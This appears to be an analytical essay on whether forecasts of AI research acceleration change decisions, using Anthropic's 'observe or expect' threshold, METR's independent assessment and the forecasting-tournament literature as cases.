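Including a forecast in a trigger lets a company act before the evidence is complete. Benchmark scores show how fast research was going when a model was being developed, so they lag behind the research. Anthropic admitted in its filing that it had failed to notice a significant acceleration until afterwards. If the measurements lag by six months and a safeguard takes a year to build, a trigger that relies only on observation will leave the company unprotected for 18 months after the acceleration begins.

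Measuring research progress also takes more judgement than the word "observe" suggests. No one can measure it precisely enough for the difference between 1.97 and 2 to mean much. In May, METR (2026) found that Anthropic's previous risk report didn't adequately support its conclusion about automated research, partly because a survey about how people used the model had too small a sample and poorly framed questions. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, conclude that the relevant abilities are becoming harder to measure.

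The main drawback of including a forecast is that outsiders can't easily check it. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to keep confidential information from other AI developers. Zinner notes that the redacted material included forecasts for future models, and that the filing didn't say which models Anthropic meant, how much acceleration it expected or when. METR had access to the redacted evidence but still found much of it open to several interpretations.

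The word "expect" also leaves the required probability unclear. People usually expect something if they think it more likely than not. But if preparing costs 1 and prevents a loss of 5, a company should act once the chance exceeds 20%. If it waits for 50%, it will often start too late. Acting at 20% is worth the cost on these numbers, even though the company will usually be preparing for something that doesn't happen, but the false alarms could make people take the next one less seriously.

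A company could also bend its forecasts to suit itself. The "or" in "observe or expect" gives some protection, because a doubling that the company has already observed still counts even if its forecast was low. But a low forecast can still delay action until the doubling is observed. It would help more if the company published a full forecast, such as a 60% chance of double the normal pace by the end of 2027, and an outside evaluator settled the question. People could then score the forecast, and they would know roughly how sure the company has to be before it acts.

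### Do forecasts change decisions?

Sceptics doubt that AI forecasts change what people do much. Sarma and colleagues say that decision makers have historically underused forecasts, and that planning based on forecasts rarely develops unless senior officials coordinate it. Karger and colleagues, who favour forecasting tournaments, concede that they are poorly suited to producing forecasts of existential risk that people can act on. The most relevant questions may take decades to resolve, and faster ones may not be relevant. Officials also want to know what to do now, which they can't learn from a probability alone.

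Grantmakers have paid for forecasting research. Open Philanthropy commissioned Mullins's study and the Hypermind forecasts, and Founders Pledge funded the work by Karger and colleagues. This funding doesn't show that a forecast changed any grant.

Karger and colleagues respond to a sceptical argument that forecasting isn't worth the effort because long-range accuracy soon falls to chance. They think the most useful forecasters will probably be people who keep updating their views of the near future, so that governments can make small adjustments in time. They argue that even modest gains, limited to the next one to five years, would save a massive number of lives in expectation.

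They also suggest making short-range questions more relevant by basing them on early warning signs of a long-run outcome. For a scenario in which AI causes major disruption to white-collar jobs by about 2040, experts in 2015 chose three such signs. Each was supposed to be closely related to the long-run outcome but only weakly related to the other two, so that each would add new information.

The focus on short horizons fits the record on AI, where some one-year benchmark forecasts were close while several forecasts for 2030 failed within a year. It would also suit the company with the three-year safeguard. But the claim about lives saved rests on multiplying the benefit of a better decision by the chance that a forecast leads to it, and sceptics argue that this chance is low. Karger and colleagues argue about what forecasts could achieve, but they do not show that forecasts have changed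 decisions.

Sarma and colleagues also argue that forecasts are useful as scenarios even when nobody agrees on the probabilities. Defence planners, for example, prepare for a crisis over Taiwan without first agreeing how likely one is. This is a good reason to have a plan, but no government can afford to prepare fully for every plausible scenario, and it needs at least rough probabilities to choose between them.

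Anthropic's threshold is the clearest documented case of a forecast about AI affecting a formal decision, though so far the forecast has mainly changed how the company classifies its situation. The policy lists what Anthropic plans to do at the threshold, including ambitious security research, comprehensive logs of its AI development and systematic tests of its models' behaviour. The list also includes better internal testing of its safeguards, a version of which Anthropic had already completed as part of the goal with the January deadline. When it announced meeting the threshold, it said it was still "evaluating the implications". The policy also recommends stricter measures for the whole industry, which Anthropic says it can't commit to following alone.

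Anthropic announced two further steps on 30 November, according to *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026). It had delayed the initial training of its next model by at least six weeks, mainly to improve security and alignment. It will also wait 14 days after training each model that "advances the frontier" before using it for research on making future models more capable. Lotz doesn't link either step to the threshold.

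As Amodei argues, the delay could hurt a company whose American rivals are rarely more than a few months behind. The waiting period is a much smaller concession, and Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, considers it wholly inadequate. Even over six generations of models, the waits would total only 84 days.

Recent events may have influenced Anthropic more than forecasts did. Amodei gave two reasons for wanting to slow down in *We Must Pace the Frontier* in September. The first was an observation, that AI had been advancing very fast since about that summer, although it worried him because of what he thought it meant for the future.

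To show that a forecast changed a decision, researchers need to know what the decision maker would have done without it. A government department could record this before it commissions a forecast, along with how it will use the result. For example, it might plan to buy a safeguard if the three-year probability is above 20% and not to buy it if the probability is below that. If the department had planned to do without the safeguard but bought it after the forecast came back at 30%, that would be good evidence that the forecast changed the decision.
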